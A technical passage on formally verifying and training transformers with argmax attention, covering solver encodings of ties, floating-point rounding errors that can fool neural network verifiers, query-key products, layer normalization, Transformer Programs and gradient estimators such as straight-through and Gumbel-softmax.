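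The margin is harmless if no allowed input has a score gap strictly between 0 and $\varepsilon$. This holds when all scores are multiples of a fixed step, as in integer arithmetic, and $\varepsilon$ equals that step. It can also hold for a finite set of token strings, but then one has to find a lower bound on the smallest nonzero gap.

### Letting every tied position win

The other workaround makes every comparison non-strict, as the basic selection constraints already do. The position that attention actually selects always satisfies these constraints, so they exclude no real input. A proof then holds under any rule that picks one of the tied positions, including the leftmost rule, the rightmost rule and even a rule that varies between machines.

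This encoding can produce false counterexamples. For $x$ from 0.25 to 1, the leftmost head's output never exceeds 2. But the encoding allows key 2 to win the tie at $x = 0.25$, so the solver can return that input with output 3. One must therefore run the deployed network on each counterexample to check it. Here the network outputs 1, so the counterexample is false.

However, a failed replay does not prove the property. On the range from 0.2496 to 1, the solver may return the same tied input, $x = 0.25$. The replay would then fail again, even though the property is false on this range.

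A linear program can tell the two situations apart. It fixes all the 0/1 variables, including those for ReLUs, at the values in the solver's answer and maximises the smallest amount $t$ by which the strict comparisons hold, counting the violation of the property as one of them. On the larger range, the optimum is $x = 0.2496$, a real counterexample where key 2 leads by 0.0008. On the smaller range, the maximum is $t = 0$, so no allowed input both produces this combination of choices and violates the property. One can therefore forbid the combination and let the solver continue.

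There are finitely many combinations, so in exact arithmetic this loop ends with either a proof or a real counterexample, provided the scores are linear in the solver's variables. The procedure follows from standard linear programming. Nobody seems to have measured how many rounds it needs on a trained attention network.

### Strict inequalities in SMT solvers

An SMT solver that works with exact fractions needs neither workaround. It can treat $x < 0.25$ as $x \le 0.25 - \delta$, where $\delta$ stands for a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary number. It picks an actual value for $\delta$ only after it has found a solution, so no input is lost. For the leftmost head and the property that the output is at most 2, the three methods give these results:

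| Method | $x$ from 0.25 to 1 (property true) | $x$ from 0.2496 to 1 (property false) |
|---|---|---|
| MILP with margin 0.001 | Proof | Wrong proof |
| MILP, any tied position may win | False counterexample at 0.25 | Counterexample, possibly the tied input 0.25 |
| SMT with exact fractions | Proof | Real counterexample |

The last row assumes that the solver computes exactly. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found that the SMT solvers then used for neural networks all used inexact arithmetic for speed.

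### Encoding average-hard attention

Average-hard attention must identify all the winners. Let $m$ be the highest score, and let the 0/1 variable $b_j$ mark whether position $j$ attains it:

$$b_j = 1 \Rightarrow s_j = m, \qquad b_j = 0 \Rightarrow s_j < m.$$

At least one $b_j$ must be 1. The second condition is strict, so a MILP solver again needs a workaround. Adding a margin excludes inputs on which some position scores below the maximum by less than $\varepsilon$. Allowing $s_j \le m$ instead lets the solver leave out tied positions and average over any non-empty subset of them. At $x = 0.25$, the possible outputs are then 1, 2 and 3, while the true output is 2. With ten tied positions, the solver can choose among 1,023 subsets.

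The output is the sum of the marked values divided by the number of marked positions. The sum is easy, because each term $w_j = b_j v_j$ again has a 0/1 factor. The division is harder, because linear constraints can divide only by a constant, and this divisor depends on the input. If exactly $r$ positions are marked, however, dividing by $r$ just means multiplying by the constant $1/r$. One can therefore add a 0/1 variable $c_r$ for each possible count:

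$$\sum_r c_r = 1, \qquad \sum_j b_j = \sum_r r\,c_r, \qquad c_r = 1 \Rightarrow o = \frac{1}{r}\sum_j w_j.$$

At the tie in the example, $c_2 = 1$ and the output is $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$.

Multiplying out the division avoids the count variables. The output $o$ is the mean of the marked values exactly when the terms $b_j(o - v_j)$ sum to zero. Each term is a 0/1 variable times a bounded quantity, so big-M constraints can represent it exactly, with the variables $b_j$ encoding the case split.

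### Rounding in the network

So far we have assumed that scores are exact. Deployed networks usually compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. A sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose the query is (1, 1, 1), the first key is (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the second is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The exact scores are equal, so the leftmost rule selects the first key. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6 for the first key and 0.6000000000000001 for the second, so argmax selects the second key. Adding from right to left swaps the two scores, and argmax selects the first key.

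Rounding can also reverse the order of two unequal scores. If we replace the 0.3 in the first key with the next larger 64-bit number, the first key has the higher score in exact arithmetic. But adding from left to right gives the same two rounded scores as before, so the second key still wins.

NumPy and PyTorch document that their argmax functions return the first of several equal maxima, which is the leftmost rule. TensorFlow's documentation does not guarantee which index its low-level ArgMax operation returns in a tie. All of these functions compare the computed scores, so their tie-breaking rules have no effect on a tie that rounding has already broken. Average-hard attention is especially sensitive to such rounding. In the example above, it would give the second key all the weight instead of half.

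The measurements of such errors come from image classifiers, whose only argmax is the final choice of label. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. They darkened an image until the verifier could barely prove that no small change would alter its label. They then took the change that brought the network closest to another label and perturbed it randomly by about $10^{-7}$ per pixel, so that rounding errors might change the label. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the same networks, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a small change that altered the label even though the verifier had proved that none would. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of these.

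Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified certifier that computes in exact arithmetic. Its proofs also failed for networks run with rounding, but in 32-bit arithmetic the failures involved image changes with a total size of only about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. In 16-bit arithmetic, the sizes rose to between $4 \times 10^{-4}$ and $9 \times 10^{-3}$. A search of the 32-bit networks found no failures for ordinary test images and the usual limits on image changes.

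That changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights of a digit classifier, adding a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next layer. This left accuracy almost the same but greatly magnified the rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and a search refuted 24 of those approvals. On a similarly altered classifier for colour photographs, the search refuted 370 approvals, or 7.9%.

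Rounding can probably affect the result in more places in an attention network, because the network compares scores in every head and not only at the output. A rounding error can also change the result more than it would in a ReLU, because argmax is discontinuous. Near the tie in the two-key example, an error of $10^{-7}$ can change the output from 3 to 1.

### Rounding in the solver

MILP solvers normally use floating-point arithmetic too, which can make them miss real counterexamples as well as report false ones. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) builds a small network around the sum $\omega + 1 - \omega$ for a very large $\omega$. The exact result is 1, but in 64-bit arithmetic, if $\omega$ is larger than $2^{53}$, adding the 1 can have no effect, and the result is 0.

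The network computed the sum in an order that gave the right answer. However, MIPVerify reported that no counterexample existed in any of 8,500 parameter settings with each of three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK), although one existed in every setting. The attack still nearly always worked when the large weight was spread over 20 or 50 layers to make it less conspicuous. Adding a very small random perturbation to the weights defeated this attack, but the authors expect that other attacks are possible.

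The same trick would work inside an attention head. If one key has the score $\omega + 1 - \omega$ and another has the score 0.5, the order of addition determines which key wins. Replay would not protect against this, because the solver returns no counterexample to replay.

The bounds that eliminate keys must also be safe, since a slightly wrong bound can remove a winning key. Directed rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Jia and Rinard suggest using it for both the bounds and the solver. Exact MILP solvers also exist, but Jia and Rinard expected them to be too slow for neural networks, and the solvers' results would apply only to a network that also computes exactly.

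### Proofs that cover the deployed arithmetic

Murray's certifier for classifiers bounds how much rounding can change the difference between two output scores, and certifies an image only if the top score leads by more than that bound.

The same idea gives a condition for attention. Suppose the computed score of each position $j$ differs from its exact score by at most $e_j$ on the whole input set. If

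$$s_j - s_k > e_j + e_k \quad \text{for every } k \ne j,$$

then exact and rounded arithmetic both select position $j$. Where no position has such a lead, a safe encoding must let every plausible winner win:

$$z_j = 1 \Rightarrow s_k - s_j \le e_j + e_k.$$

If both scores in the two-key example can be off by up to $10^{-6}$, either key may win when $x$ is within $10^{-6}$ of 0.25. As with ties, allowing either key to win can produce false counterexamples but cannot hide real ones.

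The error bounds must also include errors from earlier layers. One computes them by comparing the rounded network with an exact computation that makes the same selections, because a different selection in an earlier layer could change every later result. Murray computes such bounds layer by layer, but only for networks without attention and with continuous activation functions. Extending them to argmax attention would be new work.

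The stricter requirement reduced the share of approved images by 27 percentage points on the colour-photograph classifier, but by much less on five other classifiers. With 16-bit arithmetic, the bounds became too loose for any image to be approved.

Integer arithmetic avoids most of these problems. Mistry, Saha and Biswas encode the exact bit-level behaviour of networks that compute with integers in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. For an argmax head with integer scores, $s_j > s_k$ is equivalent to $s_j \ge s_k + 1$, so an MILP can express the leftmost rule exactly. Coarse scores tie more often, but the encoding handles every tie correctly.

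For floating-point networks, one can instead verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that ONNX, a standard file format for networks, does not specify the implementation in enough detail to do this. The few existing studies therefore mostly translate the network into C and use software verifiers. According to Murray, the largest network in that paper's benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve only a few of the problems. FMIPVerify, a MILP verifier that accounts for rounding, has been tested only on even smaller networks, with images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels.

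A proof over the real numbers therefore covers the function that the stored weights define in exact arithmetic, under the tie rules that the encoding allows. Somani similarly says that his proofs apply to the exported circuit in exact fractions, not to its bit-for-bit execution in PyTorch. He checked separately that the two sets of output scores differed by at most about $10^{-8}$. In an argmax network, such close agreement on some inputs is weak evidence of agreement on others, because a tiny score error has no effect unless two keys nearly tie. The proof applies to the deployed network only if every selection's lead is larger than its rounding error and the property holds by a margin larger than the remaining error in the output.

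## The product of queries and keys

The constraints so far describe an argmax head exactly only if its scores are linear in the solver's variables. In an ordinary transformer they are not linear, because each score multiplies a query by a key, and replacing softmax with argmax does not remove that product.

### Why the score is quadratic

Suppose the query and the key are single numbers, computed from two inputs $x$ and $y$ as $ax + b$ and $cy + d$. The score is

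$$(ax + b)(cy + d) = ac\,xy + ad\,x + bc\,y + bd.$$

The score is linear in $x$ when $y$ is fixed, but when both vary it contains the term $ac\,xy$, which no linear constraint can express. When a position attends to itself, $y = x$ and the term becomes $ac\,x^2$. A real head adds up one such product for each entry of the key. In the earlier example network with 2,048 scores, keys with 8 entries would give 16,384 products.

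Argmax depends only on how scores compare, so a solver can split the comparison into linear cases when queries and keys are single numbers. Key 1 then scores at least as high as key 2 exactly when $q(k_1 - k_2) \ge 0$, which means either $q \ge 0$ and $k_1 \ge k_2$, or $q \le 0$ and $k_1 \le k_2$. With two entries per query and key, the comparison becomes $q_1\delta_1 + q_2\delta_2 \ge 0$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the differences between the two keys' entries. The set of values satisfying this inequality has a curved boundary, so no finite list of linear cases describes it.

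Verifiers therefore enclose each product between linear bounds. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, derived such bounds for attention. For $z = xy$ with both factors between −1 and 1, they are

$$-x - y - 1 \;\le\; z \;\le\; x - y + 1.$$

At $x = y = 0$, the linear bounds allow any product from −1 to 1, while the true product is 0. Liu and colleagues (2026) still use linear relaxation for attention because exact bounds are difficult to compute.

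A solver can tighten the bounds by branching. With the two mirror-image bounds added, the largest error in the example is 1, and splitting the range of $x$ at 0 halves it. Further splits keep halving the error but never remove it, whereas a single split makes the bounds on a ReLU exact. Solvers that branch this way stop once the error is below a tolerance, so their answers are exact only up to that tolerance.

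SMT solvers can reason about products exactly. Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparisons. Verifying an argmax transformer is therefore decidable, but it is not known whether this remains true with exponentials. However, the known algorithms can take exponential time in the number of variables.

A fast general method is unlikely to exist because Ataei reduces maximum cut, a hard graph problem, to finding the largest value a single query-key score can take. He also proves that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always bound a softmax head's worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, even if the varying score changes by at most 2. The maximum-cut reduction also applies to argmax. If the competing position's score is fixed at some threshold, the varying key can win exactly when its score can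 reach that threshold.

### A sparsemax transformer with quadratic constraints

*Are Transformers More Robust?* kept the products in its lane-departure networks as quadratic constraints and gave the resulting program to Gurobi. The network in the timing tests had one layer with two heads, four numbers per query and key, and eight hidden units in the feed-forward part. It read ten time steps of driving data, and only the last one could vary. The program had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints, 400 other constraints, such as maxima, and 2,500 0/1 variables.

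Two heuristics sped up the search. One computes bounds on the attention weights: a position's weight is smallest when its own score is at its lower bound and all other scores are at their upper bounds. The resulting ranges were usually about a tenth as wide as the trivial range from 0 to 1. The other is the ring-by-ring search already described. The paper tested both on five inputs:

| Heuristic | Average time | Longest time | Average search nodes |
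|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,367 s | 3,603 s | 9.3 million |
| Interval bounds, without the weight bounds | 1,704 s | 3,605 s | 5.4 million |
| Interval bounds, with the weight bounds | 950 s | 2,937 s | 3.1 million |
| Rings of width 0.005 | 278 s | 1,277 s | 0.3 million |
| Weight bounds and rings of width 0.01 | 223 s | 644 s | 0.5 million |

Narrower rings were not always better. With a width of 0.001, one input remained undecided after an hour.

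The paper then compared five of these transformers with five ReLU networks of similar size, testing each network on 20 inputs. No perturbation of size up to 0.01 changed a ReLU network's answer in any of the 100 cases, but the same was true of the transformers in only 69 of their 100 cases.

Argmax would make much of this encoding unnecessary, since the attention in this network would need 200 binary variables instead of 2,200. Sparsemax also adds quadratic terms by multiplying real-valued weights by values. With argmax, the only quadratic terms come from the product of queries and keys.

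Both heuristics carry over. For argmax, the rule for weight bounds simply becomes the test that eliminates keys.

The paper uses a margin of $10^{-6}$ to decide which positions get positive weight. Sparsemax is continuous, so both cases give the same weights at the boundary, and one could drop the margin without introducing false counterexamples. This approach does not carry over to argmax, which is discontinuous at the boundary and needs the more careful treatment of ties.

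The solving times are also a poor guide to those for deeper networks. Only the last time step varied, so in each head 81 of the 100 scores were constant, 18 were linear, and one, for the last position attending to itself, was quadratic. In a second layer, every position can depend on the varied time step, so all 100 scores can be quadratic.

### Layer normalization

Most transformers also rescale each position's vector before attention. Layer normalization subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. A small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) explains that neighbouring linear layers can absorb everything except the division.

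Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small change in the input into a large change in the output. The vector $(x, -x)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $|x|$, so without the small constant its normalized form is $(1, -1)$ for every positive $x$ and $(-1, 1)$ for every negative $x$. A tiny change in $x$ near zero can therefore flip the sign of both entries. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that, before the learned scale and shift, no entry of a normalized vector of length $d$ can exceed $\sqrt{d-1}$ in absolute value, which is about 11.3 for 128 entries. This bound gives big-M constants that are valid for any input, though often loose.

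Dividing a query by its standard deviation does not change which key argmax selects, because it divides all of the query's scores by the same positive number. A verifier can therefore skip this division if no constant is added to the query after normalization. The divisions for the values remain, as do those for the keys, because each key has its own standard deviation.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* avoided the division by training networks that only subtract the mean and apply the learned scale and shift. With this change, the one-layer sparsemax network classified 98.31% of examples correctly, compared with 98.01% with full normalization and 98.34% with none. Normalization did not measurably improve accuracy on this small task.

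For larger models, Baroni and colleagues removed normalization after training. In GPT-2, they replaced the standard deviation in each normalization layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model in between. Removing all the normalization at once broke the model, but the gradual method worked on all four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On held-out web text, prediction loss was only 0.014 to 0.067 higher than in equally fine-tuned models that kept their normalization.

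Averages can hide rare failures, though, and rare failures matter for verification. On The Pile, a broader text collection, the largest model's average loss rose from 2.4 to 130. Its median loss barely changed, because the failures occurred mostly in a very small share of the sequences.

Somani removed all 25 normalization layers from a GPT-2-sized sparsemax model, which raised its loss by 0.0087. He had earlier tried training with a piecewise-linear replacement for normalization, but that raised the loss by 0.184. In a much smaller model, removing this replacement cut the number of solver assertions per connection between components from about 113,000 to 66,000.

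Removing normalization can make a network less expressive. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that normalization affects which attention patterns a transformer can represent. With argmax, if the keys are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, a positive query selects 3 and a negative query selects 1, so no query can select 2 alone. Normalization can give all keys the same length, and then a query equal to any one key selects that key.

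### Fixed queries and score tables

The score is linear if either the query or the key is constant. In the first layer, the query is constant if the input at the attending position is fixed. In later layers, the query must not depend on the input at all, for example because each head uses a single learned vector as its query. With such queries and no normalization, the MILP constraints for an argmax head apply unchanged to every layer.

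Such a network loses the ability to look things up by content. A head can still find the position where some feature is largest, but it cannot find the previous occurrence of the current word, because what it must look for depends on that word. One can instead fix the keys by making them depend only on position, in which case a head can compute which position to read but cannot search the contents.

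For text, a table can replace the product in the first layer. Each vector there depends only on the token and its position, so 50 tokens and 10 positions give 500 vectors and 250,000 possible scores per head. One computes all of them in advance. The table can include normalization, and even rounding errors if the deployed code always computes a given score in the same way. In the solver, a 0/1 variable $t_{i,a}$ is 1 when position $i$ holds token $a$. The score of positions $i$ and $j$ is then

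$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} S_{ij}(a,b)\, t_{i,a}\, t_{j,b},$$

where the numbers $S_{ij}(a,b)$ come from the table. Each product $w = t_{i,a} t_{j,b}$ has two 0/1 factors, so linear constraints represent it exactly:

$$w \le t_{i,a}, \qquad w \le t_{j,b}, \qquad w \ge t_{i,a} + t_{j,b} - 1, \qquad w \ge 0.$$

This method cannot prove anything about continuous changes to the word vectors. The tables also grow quickly with depth. After one layer with a single unique-hard head, the vector at each position depends on the token there and on the token and position that the head copied. That allows up to 25,000 vectors at each position, so a second-layer table would need about 60 billion scores. With four heads, there are up to three trillion vectors at each position.

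### Discrete states and attention rules written as programs

A network can keep the tables small at every layer by restricting its internal vectors to a fixed, finite set of states. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) does this for networks that run graph algorithms, such as those for finding shortest paths. Each node of the graph uses hard attention to read from one neighbour. After every step, the network replaces each node and edge vector with one of these states, so attention depends on a finite table that doesn't grow with the number of steps.

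The model handles real numbers, such as edge lengths, separately from its discrete states. These numbers can influence attention only by marking which of a node's incoming edges has the smallest or largest number. A separate module can keep the numbers, move them, add them or increase them by one, depending on the discrete states. Once the states are known, all of these operations are linear.

The states can therefore use only the order of the real numbers, not their exact sizes. Each node also receives only one message per head, so it needs several steps to average over all its neighbours, which is easy to do in one step with softmax.

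Somani removes queries and keys. In his program heads, a short program in a restricted language uses the tokens and their positions to choose where to attend, while the values remain learned linear functions. For a given token sequence, the selection is constant, so the head is linear. In the small model, this further reduced the encoding from about 66,000 to 31,000 assertions per connection. He later installed such heads in a GPT-2-sized model. These heads cannot use anything earlier layers computed to choose where to attend. The restricted language may also have no program that reproduces what a learned head does.

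### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer in which attention can depend on earlier results but every score still comes from a small table. They call it a Transformer Program because, once trained, it can be converted into an equivalent Python program. The design builds on RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers compute.

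**Named variables.** At each position, the network stores a list of categorical variables, each with one of $k$ possible values. It represents each value as a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The first two variables are the token and the position. Every categorical attention head adds a new variable without overwriting old ones, so a network with $L$ layers of $H$ such heads and no other components ends up with $2 + LH$ variables at each position. An ordinary transformer instead adds all outputs into one shared vector, where they can mix.

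For large vocabularies, several variables can describe one word. In a test on news text, the network described each of 10,000 words with four variables, each taking one of 32 values.

**The predicate matrix.** Each head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. Training determines which ones. A $k \times k$ matrix of zeros and ones, the predicate matrix, says which key value each query value is looking for. Each row contains exactly one 1. Suppose the tokens are a, b and c, the head reads the token as both query and key, and it has learned this matrix:

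| Query token | Key a | Key b | Key c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is formally still a product. For query a and key b it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix} = 1.$$

But multiplying by one-hot vectors picks out one entry of the matrix. In a solver, the score of positions $i$ and $j$ is $t_{i,a}t_{j,b} + t_{i,b}t_{j,c} + t_{i,c}t_{j,a}$, and the linear constraints above encode each term exactly. This also works in later layers, because every variable a head can read there is also one-hot.

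Each head reads from one position. If several keys match the query, the head reads from the closest match. If none match, it reads from the first position. In the sequence b, b, a, the query at the third position matches keys at b, so the head reads from the second position, the closer of the two. The queries at the first two positions match only keys at c, which doesn't occur, so the head reads from the first position. In practice the first position usually holds a start marker, which lets later layers distinguish a failed match from a successful one.

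The closest-match rule multiplies each match by a weight that falls with distance, from 1 for a neighbour to $1/N$ at distance $N$, where $N$ is the sequence length. A position's weight for itself is also $1/N$. The scores take only a few known values, so a small enough margin in a MILP excludes no input. However, without a causal mask, matches at equal distances to the left and right still tie, so an exact encoding must use the implementation's tie-breaking rule.

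**Counting matches.** Copying from one position is a poor way to count, so some heads use numerical attention. They compute the same matches, but instead of applying argmax, they add up a number from every matching position. If that number is 1 everywhere, the result is the number of matches. Later heads can add up these counts. The results are always integers in a known range, up to $N$ for a simple count and up to $N^2$ for a sum of counts.

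Each feed-forward unit reads two variables at a position and outputs a new categorical one. During training, the unit is a small neural network. Afterwards, one can run it on every possible input and store the outputs in a lookup table, which has $k^2$ entries for two categorical inputs with $k$ possible values each.

The final classifier is the only part that keeps arbitrary real weights. For each possible answer, it adds one contribution per variable, then it chooses the answer with the highest total. Each contribution is either a fixed number assigned to the variable's value or a weight times a count, so a solver can represent this step with linear constraints too.

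### What Transformer Programs give up

A predicate matrix with a single 1 per row can express "the key equals 3" but not "the key is less than 3", a type of comparison that many hand-written sorting programs use. Friedman and colleagues point out that each row could be allowed several ones. In their early tests, networks with such matrices performed about as well but were harder to understand.

The heads also cannot rank different key values by preference. With a ranking, a head could look for the most recent open bracket at the same nesting depth, as in a known construction for checking brackets. To support ranking, each query value would need an ordering of all $k$ key values instead of a single match.

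Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, measured the cost of such limits by writing correct programs by hand. In their table of costs, $V$ is the number of different symbols and $n$ is the number of digits in each number to be added:

| Task | Layers | Selecting heads per layer | Counting heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
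| Reverse a sequence | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sort a sequence | 3 | 0 | $V$ |
| Check brackets of one type | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Check brackets of two types | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Add two numbers | $n + 2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 2 | $V$ | $V$ |

Addition needs more layers for longer numbers because of carries. If two digits add up to 9, whether that column produces a carry depends on the column to its right, which may depend on the next one. The construction passes this information through $n$ layers, so ten-digit numbers take 12 layers.

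Ranking by frequency needs only two layers but a very large lookup table. When two symbols are equally frequent, the one that appears first in the sequence must come first in the answer. The matching rule can test whether two positions are equal but not whether one comes before the other, so the construction looks up the answer from all the counts and first positions together. The table grows roughly as $N^V$, where $N$ is the sequence length and $V$ is the number of symbols. It has about 260,000 entries for length 8 with six symbols and about a trillion for length 16 with ten.

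These programs show that a solution of a given size exists, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that any is the smallest possible. Some of the programs also need larger components than Friedman and colleagues used in training, where every lookup table had only two inputs.

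## Training a network whose attention is an argmax

A person writing a hard-attention program by hand decides what each head selects, but a trained network has to learn this from data, usually by gradient descent. Gradient descent computes how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, a number that measures the network's error, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With argmax attention, a tiny change in the scores almost never changes the loss, so gradient descent provides no direction for adjusting them.

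### Why the scores get no gradient

Suppose an attention head gives two positions scores of 1.0 and 0.8, and their values are 0 and 1. The target output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Argmax selects the first position, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. The loss stays at 1 if the second score rises to 0.9 or 0.99, then drops to 0 once that score passes 1.0 and argmax selects the second position. The loss is therefore a step function of the second score, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at the tie, where it does not exist.

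The same reasoning works for any number of positions and any loss. If one score is strictly highest, it stays highest after any small enough change to the scores, so the output stays the same. The gradient with respect to the scores is therefore zero except at ties. The query and key matrices affect the output only through the scores, so they get no gradient from the head.

The values do get a gradient, because the head copies the selected value and its output changes by exactly as much as that value does. In the example, gradient descent raises the value at the first position from 0 towards 1. Training can lower the loss this way, by changing what the wrongly selected position contains, without correcting the selection. The selections may still change, because keys and values come from the same vectors, but the gradient does not guide those changes.

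The remedies differ in what they use in the forward pass, which computes the output, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradient:

| Forward pass | Backward pass | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Soft weights | Exact gradient of the soft weights | Softmax with falling temperature, Gumbel-softmax |
| Hard selection | Gradient borrowed from soft weights | Straight-through, hard retrieval attention, straight-through Gumbel-softmax, ReinMax |
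| Hard selection | No gradient through the selection, only loss values | REINFORCE, gradient-free search |

If training uses soft attention weights in the forward pass, the trained function differs from the deployed one. Using argmax in the forward pass and another function's gradient in the backward pass can make the two functions match, but the gradient is then wrong. Methods that use only loss values avoid both problems but usually need many more evaluations.

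### The straight-through estimator

Let $z_j$ be 1 for the selected position and 0 for the others, and let $p$ be the softmax of the scores at temperature $\tau$. The straight-through estimator computes the output with $z$. In the backward pass it acts as if the head had used $p$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} \approx \frac{p_j}{\tau}\Big(g_j - \sum_k p_k g_k\Big), \qquad g_k = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o} \cdot v_k.$$

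Here $o$ is the hard output, and $g_k$ estimates how the loss would change with more weight on position $k$. A gradient step raises the scores of positions whose $g_k$ is below the weighted average and lowers the others.

In the example, the loss has slope $2(0 - 1) = -2$ at the hard output, so $g = (0, -2)$. At temperature 1, the softmax weights are about 0.55 and 0.45, and the surrogate gradients are about +0.495 for the first score and −0.495 for the second. A gradient descent step of size 0.25 moves the scores to about 0.876 and 0.924. The second score is now larger, so the argmax switches to it, the output becomes 1 and the loss becomes 0.

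The temperature affects only the backward pass, but it matters a great deal there:

| Temperature | Surrogate gradient for the second score |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.050 |
| 1 | −0.495 |
| 0.1 | −2.10 |
| 0.01 | −0.0000004 |

At temperature 0.01, softmax is so close to argmax that its gradient is nearly zero. Switching the selection in a single step would require a step size of about 240,000. Since the forward pass uses argmax at every temperature, one can choose a higher temperature.

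The surrogate is biased because it extrapolates the loss in a straight line from the current output. If the second value changes from 1 to 3 and the target stays at 1, the slope at output 0 is still −2, so the estimator again pushes towards the second position. But selecting that position raises the output to 3 and the loss from 1 to 4. A small increase in the output would have reduced the loss, but the only available increase is too large. At the new output the slope is +4, and the next step of 0.25 switches the selection back.

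### Sampling in hard retrieval attention

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Hard Retrieval Decoder Attention for Transformers*, trained translation models with a variant of this rule. It draws the position at random instead of taking the argmax:

1. Compute the softmax probabilities as usual, draw one position per query from them, and copy its value.
2. In the backward pass, compute the gradient for each entry of the 0/1 selection vector and pass it unchanged to the corresponding softmax probability. Ordinary backpropagation continues from there.
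3. Send the gradient for the values only to positions that some query selected. A position that several queries selected gets the sum.

Xu and colleagues justify the second step by treating the selection vector as the softmax probabilities plus noise, which makes the derivative of the vector with respect to the probabilities equal to 1. After training, the head takes the argmax of the raw scores and skips softmax. Training this way matters because switching a normally trained model to argmax lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by about 1.2 points in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

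Sampling also gives the estimator a true gradient to approximate. The loss for one draw still jumps, but the average loss over all draws is a smooth function of the scores. With values 0 and 1, the average loss is the probability of selecting the first position, 0.55, and its derivative with respect to the second score is −0.248. The straight-through rule gives −0.495 when it draws the first position and 0 when it draws the second, for an average of −0.272, which is 10% too large in magnitude. With values 0 and 3, the true derivative is +0.743 and the straight-through average is +0.521. In this case the sampled rule has the correct sign on average, whereas the argmax rule oscillated.

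### Gumbel noise

The random draw can be computed as an argmax. For each position $j$, we draw a number $u_j$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute $\gamma_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$. We then select the position with the highest $s_j + \gamma_j$. Each $\gamma_j$ follows the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

This procedure selects each position with exactly its softmax probability. Position $j$ wins with a noisy score of $x$ if its own noise is $x - s_j$ and every other noisy score is below $x$. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others, and writing $Z = e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}$, gives

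$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_j - x} \exp(-Z e^{-x})\, dx = \int_0^\infty e^{s_j} e^{-Zt}\, dt = \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z},$$

where the second integral substitutes $t = e^{-x}$.

All the randomness is now in the added noise, which does not depend on the parameters. Only the argmax still blocks the gradient. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replace it with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

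$$y_j = \frac{e^{(s_j + \gamma_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(s_k + \gamma_k)/\tau}}.$$

Another group published the same distribution independently, under the name concrete distribution.

For the scores 1.0 and 0.8, suppose the uniform draws are 0.5 and 0.7. The noise is then about 0.37 and 1.03, and the noisy scores are 1.37 and 1.83, so the argmax selects the second position. The relaxed weights are (0.39, 0.61) at temperature 1 and (0.01, 0.99) at temperature 0.1. Lowering the temperature brings them closer to the hard selection (0, 1).

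It also makes the gradient noisier. With values 0 and 1, the head's relaxed output is the second weight. The derivative of its average under true sampling is 0.248, and the relaxed derivative varies from draw to draw around a mean that depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Mean of the relaxed derivative | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.166 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.248 | 2.0 |

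At temperature 1, the estimate varies little between draws but is a third too small. At 0.01, it is correct on average, but a single draw is useless because the estimate is nearly zero unless the two noisy scores almost tie, and then it can reach 25. Jang and colleagues therefore start at a high temperature and lower it to a small value above zero.

### Hard forward passes with Gumbel noise

Their straight-through variant takes the argmax of the noisy scores in the forward pass and uses the gradient of $y$ in the backward pass. It differs from the rule of Xu and colleagues only in using the same noise in both passes, so the soft weights in the backward pass favour the position the forward pass selected. Jang and colleagues argue that plain straight-through has higher variance because it lacks this match.

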